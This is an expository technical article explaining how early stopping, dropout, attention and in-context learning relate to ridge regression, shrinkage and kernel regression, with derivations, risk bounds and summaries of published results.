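# Deep-learning techniques as classical statistical estimators: proofs, experiments and limits

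## Estimators, regularization and the senses in which two procedures can be equivalent

Deep learning fits neural networks with many layers to data, usually by gradient descent, which moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the network's error. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), engineers still rely on "methods discovered largely through trial and error rather than first principles". Theorists later recognized some of these methods as procedures that statisticians had used for decades. Stopping a training run early acts much like ridge regression, which Hoerl and Kennard analyzed in 1970. Attention, the central operation in language models, has the form of a weighted average that statisticians call kernel regression.

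A proof that a deep-learning technique matches a classical estimator covers a setting simple enough to solve, often a linear model with squared error, which is very different from a large language model. The match may explain why the technique works at scale, or it may hold only in the simple case. Deciding which requires knowing how strong the claimed equivalence is and which of its assumptions still hold in the large model. Both questions require some vocabulary from regression.

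### Least squares and ridge regression

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess at an unknown quantity or function. In linear regression the data are $n$ observations, each with $p$ input numbers and one outcome. Stack the inputs into a matrix $X$ and the outcomes into a vector $y$, and assume $y = X\beta + \varepsilon$, where $\beta$ holds the unknown coefficients and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Least squares picks the coefficients that minimize $\|y - Xb\|^2$. If the columns of $X$ are linearly independent, the answer is

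$$\hat\beta_{\text{LS}} = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

Trouble starts when two inputs nearly move together. Then $X^\top X$ is almost impossible to invert, and a small change in the noise can throw the coefficients a long way. Ridge regression adds a charge for size and minimizes $\|y - Xb\|^2 + \lambda\|b\|^2$. Setting the gradient to zero gives $-2X^\top(y - Xb) + 2\lambda b = 0$, and solving for $b$ gives

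$$\hat\beta_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is least squares, and as $\lambda$ grows the coefficients go to zero. Any positive $\lambda$ makes the inverse exist, even when there are more coefficients than observations.

Some authors divide the squared error by $n$, which replaces $\lambda$ with $n\lambda$ in the formula above. The penalty also depends on the units of the inputs. Recording a distance in metres instead of kilometres makes its coefficient a thousand times smaller, so the penalty has little effect on it. Statisticians therefore usually rescale the inputs to equal variance before fitting.

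Ridge shrinks the least-squares coefficients more in some directions than in others. The matrix $X^\top X$ has $p$ perpendicular directions (its eigenvectors), and the eigenvalue $d_j^2$ measures how much the inputs vary along direction $j$. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that ridge multiplies the least-squares coefficient in that direction by $d_j^2/(d_j^2+\lambda)$, the shrinkage factor. With $\lambda = 10$, this factor is 91% when $d_j^2 = 100$ and 9% when $d_j^2 = 1$. Theorists usually show that another technique behaves like ridge by working out its shrinkage factors and comparing them with ridge's.

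Regularization means steering a fit towards smaller or simpler solutions. Ridge regression does this with an explicit penalty. Its closest counterpart in deep learning is weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights by a small fraction at each training step. Regularization is implicit when the training procedure favours such solutions without a penalty in the objective.

### Why a biased estimate can be the better one

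Take a single coefficient with true value $\beta$ and an estimate $\hat\beta$ that is right on average but has variance $v$. Bias is the gap between an estimator's average over repeated datasets and the truth; variance is its scatter around that average. Now keep only a fraction $s$ of the estimate. The squared bias becomes $(1-s)^2\beta^2$, the variance drops to $s^2v$, and the expected squared error is their sum:

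$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s\hat\beta - \beta)^2\big] = (1-s)^2\beta^2 + s^2 v.$$

At $s = 1$ the slope of this expression is $2v$, which is positive, so moving $s$ slightly below one always lowers the error. A small amount of shrinkage adds very little squared bias, while the variance falls roughly in proportion to the shrinkage. The error is smallest at $s = \beta^2/(\beta^2+v)$. With $\beta = 2$ and $v = 4$, the best fraction is one half, which reduces the error from 4 to 2. But if $\beta$ is really 5, the same fraction gives an error of 7.25, compared with 4 without shrinkage.

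With one input, the least-squares estimate has variance $v = \sigma^2/d^2$, and ridge multiplies that estimate by $s = d^2/(d^2+\lambda)$. The best penalty is therefore the ratio of noise to signal, $\lambda = \sigma^2/\beta^2$. This penalty is hard to choose in practice because $\beta$ is not known in advance.

This is consistent with the Gauss–Markov theorem, by which least squares has the lowest variance among linear unbiased estimators. As *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) points out, lowest variance among unbiased estimators does not mean lowest error. Hoerl and Kennard proved that some positive $\lambda$ always gives ridge a lower mean squared error than the unpenalized fit, a result restated in *High heritability does not imply accurate prediction* (2020). The theorem does not give the value of $\lambda$, and the gain can be tiny. On a standard dataset of Boston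 house prices, *Linear Model and Extensions* reports a squared prediction error of 29.1 for ridge and 29.4 for least squares. With 200 columns of pure noise added to the inputs, ridge did much better.

Prediction is judged by excess risk, which is how much worse an estimator predicts on new data than the best rule of its class. If $L(w)$ is the expected squared error of coefficients $w$ on a new observation and $w^*$ minimizes it, the excess risk of an estimate $\hat w$ is $\mathbb{E}[L(\hat w)] - L(w^*)$. *The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems* (2021) splits ridge's excess risk into a bias term and a variance term, just as in the one-coefficient case. For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* (2026) derives an approximate excess risk that falls until $\lambda$ reaches a ratio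 of noise to squared signal, then rises.

Minimizing error in the coefficients is different from minimizing error in the predictions, so a theorem about one may not apply to the other. *Linear Model and Extensions* compares several ways of choosing $\lambda$ in a simulation with uncorrelated inputs, and the value that minimizes coefficient error gives the worst predictions on new data.

### Ridge as a Bayesian forecast

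The ratio of noise to signal also appears if one treats $\beta$ as random. Suppose that before seeing any data a statistician believes each coefficient comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$ (the prior), and that the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the data and gives the posterior

$$p(\beta \mid y) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|y - X\beta\|^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\beta\|^2}{2\tau^2}\right).$$

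Multiplying the exponent by $-2\sigma^2$ gives the ridge objective with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$, so the most probable $\beta$ is the ridge estimate. Because the exponent is quadratic, the posterior is Gaussian and its peak is also its mean. Ridge is therefore the posterior mean, as Zhao (2026) states in *From Approximation to Emergence*. This $\lambda$ is the best penalty for a single coefficient, with the unknown $\beta^2$ replaced by its prior average $\tau^2$.

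The posterior predictive is the Bayesian forecast of the next observation, averaged over parameter values weighted by their probability given the data. For a new input $x_\star$, its mean is $x_\star^\top\hat\beta_{\text{ridge}}$. A model that forecasts optimally under these assumptions must therefore output the ridge prediction, regardless of how it computes it.

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, note that ridge's average risk depends only on the means and variances of the prior and the noise. The same $\lambda$ is therefore the best ridge penalty for any distributions with those means and variances, Gaussian or not. The Gaussian assumption matters for the stronger claim that no other estimator has lower average risk.

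### The techniques and their classical counterparts

Three of the techniques are used during training. Early stopping halts training before the loss on the training data has finished falling, and its counterpart is ridge regression. Dropout sets randomly chosen hidden units to zero at each training step. Its counterpart is a ridge penalty whose strength adapts to the data. Label smoothing lowers a classifier's target probability for the correct class to slightly below 1 and spreads the remainder over the other classes. Its counterpart is shrinkage, which pulls an estimate towards a fixed value.

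The other two concern the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. In an attention layer, each position in the text takes a weighted average of information from other positions, with larger weights where a learned measure of similarity is high. The classical counterpart is kernel regression, which predicts by averaging observed outputs and gives more weight to those whose inputs are close to the query. In-context learning is a model's use of examples in its prompt to perform a task without changing its parameters. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews two interpretations of in-context learning. One is that the model performs gradient descent on the examples within the forward pass, and the other is that it uses Bayesian inference to infer which task the examples come from.

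### Five strengths of equivalence

The phrase "acts like" covers claims of very different strength. The strongest is an exact identity, where two procedures give the same output on every dataset that the assumptions allow. Ali and colleagues prove one for gradient descent on least squares, started from zero with small enough steps. The coefficients after step $k$ are exactly the minimizer of squared error plus a quadratic penalty $\beta^\top Q_k\beta$, where the matrix $Q_k$ depends on the inputs and on $k$, so whatever holds for the penalized problem also holds for the stopped run. If the model gains a second layer or the loss changes, the identity no longer guarantees even approximate agreement, and the equivalence becomes a hypothesis that could fail wherever the proof's assumptions do. The penalty also differs from ridge's, and no rule for converting stopping time into $\lambda$ makes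 gradient descent and ridge agree in every direction.

An approximate equivalence holds only in a limit or after dropping higher-order terms. For instance, gradient descent with a finite step size $\eta$ closely follows the path that infinitely small steps would take on a modified loss, which is the original loss plus $\eta/4$ times the squared length of its gradient. Outside the limit, the accuracy of the approximation depends on the size of the dropped terms, which has to be measured. The best-known case replaces a network with its first-order Taylor expansion around its initial weights. Training this expansion on squared error amounts to kernel ridge regression, which is ridge regression on a fixed set of nonlinear features. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model stays close to this regime. They also say that the approximation misses how networks learn new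 features and often predicts that networks need more data than they do.

A risk bound limits one procedure's excess risk, or a related error, to within a stated factor of the other's. Ali and colleagues prove that if gradient descent takes infinitely small steps for a time $t$, its error in estimating the coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with $\lambda = 1/t$ (here with the penalty scaled by $n$), for any inputs and any $t$. For prediction on new inputs, they prove the same factor only on average over possible true coefficients. The two procedures can still disagree on individual predictions. For a model outside the assumptions, the bound is at most a reason to think that swapping one procedure for the other may increase the error only slightly.

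A construction is a proof that some setting of a network's weights carries out a procedure. Consider one step of gradient descent from zero on $n$ examples in a prompt. The resulting prediction for a query $x_\star$ is

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\langle x_\star, x_i\rangle,$$

a sum of the example outcomes weighted by similarity to the query. A simplified attention layer can compute exactly this sort of sum, and Zhao sketches the weights that do it. So the architecture is capable of the step. Whether training finds those weights is a separate matter, and so is what finding them would cost: "expressivity does not imply sample or compute efficiency", in the words of *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026).

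Last, a behavioural match is an observed agreement between the outputs of a trained model and an estimator on the inputs tested. *On Theoretical Interpretations of Concept-Based In-Context Learning* (2025) describes experiments in which trained transformers reproduce least squares or ridge on regression prompts. It also reports that a model trained on too few distinct tasks performs poorly on new ones, but approaches the best linear estimators once task diversity passes a critical level. Two algorithms that agree on every tested prompt can still differ on others. Zhao gives a reason to expect this. A transformer may learn to rescale directions to suit the inputs it usually saw in training, and the same rescaling can worsen its predictions when the inputs have a different covariance.

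A logically stronger sense of equivalence does not always provide more knowledge about large models. An exact identity about linear regression may imply nothing about a language model. A behavioural match measured on that language model is logically weaker, but it does at least describe the model being studied.

### Proofs, controlled experiments and pretrained models

An experimenter can vary the assumptions that a proof holds fixed, one at a time, and see where the equivalence fails. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* by estimating a hidden penalty from the final weights. When training ends early, the gradient of the loss is not yet zero. If the final weights minimize the loss plus some hidden penalty, the penalty's gradient must cancel the remaining gradient of the loss, so one can solve for the penalty.

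The first experiment used linear regression, which the theorem covers, with 1,000 observations and 10 coefficients. One run gives only 10 equations for the 55 unknowns in the penalty matrix, but pooling runs on several datasets recovered the matrix that Ali and colleagues predict. A single run was enough to fit only a diagonal penalty. Retraining with this penalty gave the same weights as early stopping even though it differed from the predicted matrix, so reproducing the model does not show that the true penalty has been found.

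They then moved from linear models to deep classifiers of handwritten digits trained with dropout. For each network, they fitted a plain ridge penalty and retrained with it in place of dropout. The retrained networks did not recover the original test performance. This is good evidence against plain ridge as a substitute for dropout in such networks. It bears less on the proofs about dropout, because the penalty in those proofs depends on the data and varies across weights.

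Tests on pretrained language models can't ensure that a theorem's assumptions hold, because nobody chose the training text to satisfy them. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) lists the mismatches for in-context learning. Theorists train models on structured prompts of input–output pairs, whereas language models acquire the ability from general pretraining and often face prompts without that structure. Some results also look plainly unlike regression. The same paper cites experiments in which random labels in the prompt worked almost as well as true ones, although random labels would ruin a ridge estimate. *The Illusion of Replacement* cites others in which the order of the examples changed the answer. Order cannot affect a ridge estimate, because it depends on the data only through $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$, which are sums over examples.

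Theory sometimes carries over to large pretrained models. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) tests whether results proved for small transformers apply to them, using predictions about copying and retrieval, and finds that basic limits of the architecture still hold. When a prediction fails on a pretrained model, however, the test alone rarely identifies the cause, because the nonlinear layers, the training text and the prompt format all differ from what the theorem assumes. Separating their effects requires controlled training runs.

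Researchers disagree about how much to expect from theory. *Position* (2026), which argues for putting ideas at the centre of machine-learning research, holds that theories are typically partial and that understanding a trained model requires probing it directly. Simon and colleagues accept that the systems theory can explain are primitive compared with a language model, but they expect theories of single components to be useful long before anyone has a theory of the whole. Their best example is a rule for how the learning rate should change with a network's width, which lets engineers tune a small model and reuse the settings on a large one. The rule is derived for the limit of infinite width, and the theory does not fully explain why it works so well at practical widths.

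## Proofs that early stopping acts like ridge regression

Ali and colleagues trace early stopping to 1974 work on inverse problems, which involve recovering a cause from noisy measurements of its effects, and to work on neural networks in the late 1980s. The usual explanation for why it works is that training fits the main pattern in the data before the noise, so stopping at the right moment keeps most of the pattern and little of the noise. For linear regression, a short calculation makes this explanation exact.

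### Gradient descent one direction at a time

Take the loss $\frac{1}{2n}\|y - Xb\|^2$ and start at $b = 0$. A gradient step of size $\epsilon$ changes the coefficients to

$$b^{(k)} = b^{(k-1)} + \frac{\epsilon}{n}X^\top\big(y - Xb^{(k-1)}\big).$$

The eigenvectors of $X^\top X/n$ split this update into separate one-dimensional problems. In one such direction, let $s$ be the eigenvalue, $b$ the current coefficient and $\hat b$ the least-squares coefficient. The slope of the loss is $s(b - \hat b)$, so each step multiplies the remaining gap between $b$ and $\hat b$ by $1 - \epsilon s$. After $k$ steps from zero, the coefficient is

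$$\big(1 - (1-\epsilon s)^k\big)\,\hat b.$$

As the steps become smaller and more numerous with the total $t = k\epsilon$ held fixed, $(1-\epsilon s)^k$ approaches $e^{-ts}$, so the shrinkage factor for gradient descent approaches $1 - e^{-ts}$. The ridge factor is $s/(s+\lambda)$, with the penalty scaled by $n$ as in the risk bound of the previous section. If $s = 0$, the data carry no information about the direction and its coefficient stays at zero, so the formula also works with more coefficients than observations.

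The usual conversion between the two methods is $\lambda = 1/t$. The table below shows the factors for $t = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. Its last column gives the penalty that would make ridge match gradient descent exactly in each direction.

| Eigenvalue $s$ | Early stopping, $1-e^{-10s}$ | Ridge, $s/(s+0.1)$ | Penalty for exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.058 |
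| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

Both methods mostly keep the directions in which the inputs vary a lot and mostly suppress the others. They nearly agree when $ts$ is small, because both factors are then close to $ts$. They differ most in the high-variance directions. At $s = 1$, ridge leaves out 9% of the least-squares coefficient and gradient descent leaves out 0.005%.

Setting $\lambda = 0.058$ instead makes the factors equal at $s = 0.1$, but they still differ elsewhere. At $s = 1$, ridge keeps 0.945 and gradient descent keeps 1.00. At $s = 0.01$, ridge keeps 0.147 and gradient descent keeps 0.095.

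### The penalty that a stopping time implies

The last column of the table comes from setting $s/(s+q)$ equal to $1 - e^{-ts}$ and solving for $q$:

$$q(s) = \frac{s}{e^{ts} - 1}.$$

These values are the eigenvalues of the continuous-time version of $Q_k$, the data-dependent penalty matrix from the previous section. As $s$ goes to zero, $q(s)$ rises to $1/t$. Plain ridge with $\lambda = 1/t$ therefore applies nearly the same penalty as early stopping in the weakest directions and a larger penalty in all the others.

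The matrix also has a Bayesian interpretation. Ali and colleagues point out that the stopped estimate is the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior whose variance in each direction is proportional to $1/q(s)$. In the example, the prior variance at $s = 1$ is about 2,000 times the variance at $s = 0.01$. Stopping early is appropriate if one expects the large coefficients to lie along the directions in which the inputs vary most, while plain ridge corresponds to having no such expectation.

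Engineers usually change the step size during training. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, show that the identity survives almost any schedule. With step sizes $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_T$, the shrinkage factor becomes

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{T}(1 - \eta_i s),$$

and the result again solves a ridge problem with its own penalty in each direction. With large steps the product can turn negative. Gradient descent then overshoots the least-squares coefficient, which corresponds to a negative penalty. They also prove a partial converse: a single gradient step reproduces plain ridge exactly if each eigenvector direction gets its own step size, $1/(s+\lambda)$. Nobody would train a model this way, but the calculation identifies what ordinary gradient descent lacks, since it uses one step size for every direction.

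Early stopping pulls the coefficients towards their starting values. When those values are not zero, its counterpart is a penalty on the distance from them. Neural networks start from random weights, or from pretrained weights when engineers fine-tune them, so early stopping pulls them towards those weights, whereas weight decay pulls them towards zero.

The results above don't determine when to stop. *Early stopping and non-parametric regression* (Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu, 2013) gives a stopping rule for gradient descent with kernel methods, which fit flexible curves instead of straight lines. In a simulation with 100 observations, the error fell until about the twentieth step, then rose as the curve began to fit noise. The rule stops training when the sum of the step sizes so far, which corresponds to $t$, passes a threshold computed from the inputs and the noise variance. It needs no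 held-out data, and for several standard classes of smooth functions it reaches the best error rate that any method can guarantee.

Sonthalia and colleagues prove that early stopping helps whenever the steps are small and continued training would eventually keep more of every least-squares coefficient than the best ridge penalty does. The proof treats the true coefficients as random, with equal variance in all directions. A small constant step size always meets the condition, because training then converges to least squares. A step size that decays like $1/k^2$ may not meet it, because the steps add up to a finite total and training never reaches least squares.

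### Bounds on the extra error

Different shrinkage factors need not produce very different errors. In a direction with shrinkage factor $g$ and true coefficient $\beta$, the squared bias is $(1-g)^2\beta^2$, as before, and the variance is $\sigma^2g^2/(ns)$. To compare the methods at $\lambda = 1/t$, Ali and colleagues write $x = ts$ and use two inequalities that hold for every $x \ge 0$:

$$e^{-x} \le \frac{1}{1+x}, \qquad 1 - e^{-x} \le 1.2985\,\frac{x}{1+x}.$$

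Gradient descent never has more bias than ridge, by the first inequality. Its shrinkage factor is at most 1.2985 times ridge's, by the second, so its variance is at most $1.2985^2 \approx 1.69$ times as large. Summing over the directions gives the factor of 1.69 for the whole estimate.

This argument requires only that the outcomes follow a linear model with uncorrelated noise of equal variance. The noise need not be Gaussian, and the inputs and true coefficients can take any values. The same bound holds for predictions at the training inputs. Proving a bound for new inputs is harder because the population varies in different directions from the sample, so errors in separate directions interact and can't be compared one at a time. Averaging over true coefficients with mean zero, equal variance and no correlation removes these interactions, which is why the bound for new inputs holds only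 on average.

Under the same averaging, the bound is tighter when each method uses its best setting. The lowest average error of gradient descent is then between 1 and 1.2147 times that of ridge. The ratio can't be below 1 in the Gaussian case, because ridge with the best penalty is optimal there. The same limit holds for other distributions because the average errors of both methods depend only on means and variances.

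In simulations, the errors of early stopping and ridge regression were closer than these bounds guarantee. With 500 observations and 1,000 coefficients, the ratio of their errors at $\lambda = 1/t$ peaked at 1.22, and at the best settings it was 1.0036. When the authors instead matched each stopping time with the penalty that gave a coefficient vector of equal length, the ratio never exceeded 1.005. They had no theory to explain this closer agreement.

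### Why ridge can fall far behind

Averaging over signals with no preferred direction favours ridge, because ridge is optimal in that case. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, drop that assumption and compare the methods one problem at a time. They prove that for every nonnegative ridge penalty, some stopping time gives gradient descent an excess risk within a constant factor of ridge's. But on some problems, the excess risk of ridge, even with the best penalty, exceeds that of gradient descent by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size.

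Their theorem covers new inputs, whereas Ali and colleagues could cover them only on average over signals without a preferred direction. However, it assumes more about the data. After rescaling to remove correlations, the inputs must have independent entries without heavy tails. The linear model must be correct, the signal cannot be too large relative to the noise, and a technical symmetry condition must hold. The constant depends on the tails and the signal-to-noise ratio, and it may exceed 1.69.

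Gradient descent has the advantage because its bias decays faster. In a direction with eigenvalue $s$, ridge leaves out a fraction $1/(1+ts)$ of the coefficient, while gradient descent leaves out $e^{-ts}$. Suppose one direction has eigenvalue 1 and a true coefficient of 10, and 1,000 other directions have eigenvalue 0.01 and contain only noise. Let $\sigma^2/n = 0.01$. A small ridge penalty preserves most of the strong coefficient but also admits noise from the weak directions. Ridge does best near $\lambda = 0.051$, where it keeps 95% of the strong coefficient and 16% of each weak one. Its mean squared prediction error at the training inputs, excluding unavoidable noise, is then 0.51. Gradient descent does best near $t = 5$, where it keeps 99.3% of the strong coefficient and only 5% of each weak one. Its error is 0.038, about 13 times lower.

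To see how the gap grows with sample size, Wu and colleagues consider eigenvalues that decay like $i^{-a}$ and a number $r$ that is larger when the signal is more concentrated in the leading directions. The best rate any method can guarantee over such problems is $n^{-2ar/(1+2ar)}$. Gradient descent achieves this rate for every $r$, but ridge achieves it only up to $r = 1$. Beyond that, ridge's excess risk on some problems falls no faster than $n^{-2a/(1+2a)}$. With $a = 2$ and $r = 3$, the rates are about $n^{-0.92}$ for gradient descent and $n^{-0.80}$ for ridge, so at a million observations the ridge rate is about five times larger, ignoring constants. Statisticians had long suspected this limit on ridge, which they call saturation, but the first formal proof appeared in 2023.

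### One pass through the data

Full gradient descent uses all the data at every step, but engineers usually train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small part of the data. Wu and colleagues analyze a version of SGD that uses each observation exactly once and repeatedly halves the step size. They find that neither full gradient descent nor this version of SGD always has an error within a constant factor of the other's.

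One-pass SGD can do worse than gradient descent when much of the signal lies in weak directions, because these take many steps to learn and SGD takes only $n$, one per sample. With $a = 3$ and $r = 0.2$, for instance, its excess risk falls roughly like $n^{-0.4}$, against $n^{-0.55}$ for gradient descent, which can reuse the data for as many steps as necessary.

In the case where SGD does better, one direction has eigenvalue $n^{-0.9}$ and contains all the signal, while at least $n^2$ very weak directions share a total variance of about 1. With only $n$ observations, each input has a nearly unique pattern in the weak directions, so a method that revisits the data can fit the outcomes partly through these patterns instead of through the signal. The weak directions act like an extra ridge penalty of about $1/n$, which no stopping time removes. This penalty is about $n^{-0.1}$ times the strong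 eigenvalue, so the estimate misses about that fraction of the coefficient, and the excess risk is at least of order $n^{-0.2}$. One-pass SGD uses each observation only once, and its excess risk is of order $(\log n)/n$.

This proves that the two methods differ in principle, but SGD's advantage appears only with enormous samples. With the theorem's step sizes, one pass over a million observations would leave about 87% of the strong coefficient unlearned on average, because $n^{0.1}$ is only about 4.

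When the eigenvalues fall quickly and without abrupt drops, as under a power law with $a > 1$, gradient descent is again at most a constant factor worse than one-pass SGD. Multi-pass SGD includes both methods as special cases, since stopping after the first pass gives one-pass SGD, and shrinking the steps while adding passes gives gradient descent. With the right settings, multi-pass SGD is therefore never worse than the better of the two. It is an open question whether it can also beat both by a growing factor on some problems.

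### When the best penalty beats the best stopping time

One result seems to conflict with this equivalence. Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent*, conclude that optimal explicit regularization can be nearly efficient where optimal early stopping cannot. They assume that the true coefficients are random and uncorrelated, each with variance $\tau^2/p$. The best ridge penalty is then $\lambda^* = \sigma^2 p/(\tau^2 n)$, and its error is their benchmark.

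Their formulas show why early stopping misses the benchmark. In a direction with eigenvalue $s$, the optimal fraction to leave out is $\lambda^*/(s+\lambda^*)$. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ leaves out $(1-\eta s)^t$ after $t$ steps, and its extra error is proportional to the square of the difference between these two fractions. No single stopping time makes this difference zero for several different eigenvalues, so early stopping reaches the benchmark only in trivial cases, such as when all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal.

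Stark and Steinberger also add the penalty to the loss and run gradient descent on the sum. If the penalty is at least $\lambda^*$ and the steps are small enough, the expected prediction error falls at every iteration. At $\lambda^*$ it converges to the benchmark, so there is no statistical reason to stop early. However, one has to estimate $\lambda^*$ first. Their estimator takes about as much computation as fitting ridge once, which is a saving only over cross-validation with many candidate penalties.

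These theorems are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues, who ignore constant factors. Wu and colleagues say that gradient descent "dominates" ridge even if it is 20% worse on most problems, as long as its disadvantage stays bounded and ridge is sometimes worse by a growing factor. Stark and Steinberger ask whether early stopping reaches the optimum exactly, and they count any positive gap as failure. Under their assumptions, this gap is at most 21.47% by the bound of Ali and colleagues, and it was 0.36% in the simulation with 500 observations.

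The assumptions about the signal also differ. A signal with equal variance in all directions is ridge's best case, while the large gains from early stopping need a signal concentrated where the inputs vary most. Stark and Steinberger say that their results fail if the true coefficients point along the leading eigenvector. In ridge's best case, early stopping's average error is at most about a fifth higher than ridge's, but ridge's disadvantage on a concentrated signal has no fixed limit. Early stopping is therefore less risky for someone who can tune either method well but doesn't know where the signal lies.

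### Logistic regression and other convex losses

All these calculations rely on the exact formulas that squared error provides. Logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a class, has no such formulas. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, work instead from an inequality that holds for any convex loss $f$ with a gradient that does not change too abruptly. If gradient descent starts at zero and reaches $\theta$ after $T$ sufficiently small steps of size $\eta$, then for every point $z$,

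$$f(\theta) - f(z) \le \frac{1}{2\eta T}\big(\|z\|^2 - \|\theta - z\|^2\big).$$

The proof tracks the squared distance between the current weights and $z$. Because the loss is convex, the change in this distance at each step bounds the difference in loss. Summing these bounds over the steps cancels every distance except the first and the last.

The inequality limits how far early stopping can be from an explicit penalty. Let $\lambda = 1/(\eta T)$ and let $u$ minimize $f(z) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|z\|^2$. Setting $z = u$ gives

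$$f(\theta) - f(u) \le \frac{\lambda}{2}\big(\|u\|^2 - \|\theta-u\|^2\big).$$

Because the penalized loss curves upwards at least as strongly as its penalty, moving from its minimum $u$ to $\theta$ must raise it by at least $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-u\|^2$. Rearranging gives

$$f(u) - f(\theta) \le \frac{\lambda}{2}\big(\|\theta\|^2 - \|u\|^2 - \|\theta-u\|^2\big).$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the loss and gives $\|\theta - u\| \le \|\theta\|/\sqrt{2}$, so the distance from the penalized solution $u$ to $\theta$ is at most 71% of the length of $\theta$. The angle between the two solutions is therefore at most 45 degrees, and $\theta$ is between about 0.59 and 3.41 times as long as $u$. Wu and colleagues quote the same limits, 0.585 to 3.415 and $\pi/4$, from their 2025 work on logistic regression.

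These bounds are general but loose. Two classifiers whose weight vectors are 45 degrees apart can disagree on many inputs, and a threefold difference in the vectors' lengths can push one classifier's predicted probabilities much closer to 0 or 1 than the other's.

Paik and colleagues bound the prediction error of early stopping and ridge in linear, logistic and Poisson regression (a model for counts). Both methods' bounds have the same rate, $b\sqrt{d/n}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of coefficients and $b$ limits the length of the comparison vector. The bounds hold even if the model is wrong, but they are coarse, since ordinary least squares achieves the faster rate $d/n$ when the linear model is correct. Equal upper bounds also do not prove that the two methods have equal errors. Wu and colleagues list the comparison between early stopping and a ridge penalty in logistic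 regression as an open problem, so neither the constant-factor guarantee nor ridge's saturation can be assumed to carry over from squared error.

The link between early stopping and ridge regression also depends on using gradient descent. Exponentiated gradient descent multiplies positive weights by a factor at each step and rescales them to sum to one. It measures distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, so the natural counterpart to stopping it early is a penalty on that divergence rather than a ridge penalty. Paik and colleagues note that when the loss is linear in the weights, stopping early and adding this penalty trace out identical paths.

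The basic inequality requires convexity, which neural networks with hidden layers lack. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Regularization-wise double descent*, trained a two-layer network on data from a linear model and compared early stopping with a squared penalty on the weights. As they weakened the penalty, the test error fell, rose and fell again, a pattern called double descent. Training longer without a penalty did not produce this pattern. Converting training time into penalty strength can stretch or compress the horizontal axis of the error curve, but it can't add a second descent. Penalizing the second layer more than the first removed the double descent and reduced the lowest test error, much as separate penalties for separate directions do in the linear case.

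They saw a different mismatch in a five-layer image classifier trained with 20% of its labels corrupted. Both early stopping and the penalty produced double descent, but only the penalty reached its best performance twice, in two separate ranges of strength.

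## Proofs that dropout acts like a data-dependent ridge penalty

In 1995, before dropout was invented, Christopher Bishop showed that training a network on inputs with a little added Gaussian noise is approximately the same as adding an L2-type penalty to the loss. The penalty is on the squared slope of the output with respect to the inputs, because a steep function turns a small change in the input into a large error. In a linear model the slope is the coefficient vector, so this is the ridge penalty.

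The linear case takes one line. Add independent noise of variance $\nu^2$ to every input. Each prediction then gains a random term with mean zero and variance $\nu^2\|b\|^2$, so over $n$ observations the expected squared error is

$$\|y - Xb\|^2 + n\nu^2\|b\|^2.$$

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, note that dropout acts as a data-dependent ridge penalty in linear regression for any amount of noise. Squared error is quadratic, so there are no higher-order terms to drop.

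### The exact penalty in linear regression

Dropout uses multiplicative noise instead. Let $p$ now stand for the probability of keeping an input. Dropout multiplies each input by a random mask that equals $1/p$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise. The mask has mean 1 and variance $1/p - 1 = (1-p)/p$. The masked prediction for observation $i$ therefore has the usual mean, $x_i^\top b$, and variance $\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_j x_{ij}^2 b_j^2$. Summing over observations gives the expected loss

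$$\|y - Xb\|^2 + \frac{1-p}{p}\sum_j \|c_j\|^2\, b_j^2,$$

where $c_j$ is the column of $X$ that holds feature $j$. This is an exact identity between the expected dropout loss and a penalized loss. (Some authors leave the kept inputs unscaled and multiply the final coefficients by $p$, which gives the same estimate.)

If the columns are orthogonal, each coefficient has its own separate problem, with the solution

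$$b_j = \frac{c_j^\top y}{\|c_j\|^2 + \frac{1-p}{p}\|c_j\|^2} = p\,\frac{c_j^\top y}{\|c_j\|^2}.$$

Every coefficient is $p$ times its least-squares value, whatever the feature's scale. With $p = 0.5$, dropout halves the coefficients of both a feature with $\|c_j\|^2 = 100$ and one with $\|c_j\|^2 = 1$. Plain ridge with $\lambda = 10$ keeps 91% of the first coefficient and 9% of the second, as in the earlier example, so changing a feature's units changes ridge's predictions but not dropout's.

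Dropout in linear regression is thus ridge on columns rescaled to length one, with $\lambda = (1-p)/p$. On standardized inputs it is the same as plain ridge. Like ridge, dropout shrinks the coefficients of correlated features more in some directions than in others. For two standardized features with correlation 0.9 and $p = 0.5$, it keeps 66% of the least-squares coefficient along their sum and 9% along their difference, so it discourages giving two similar features large coefficients of opposite sign.

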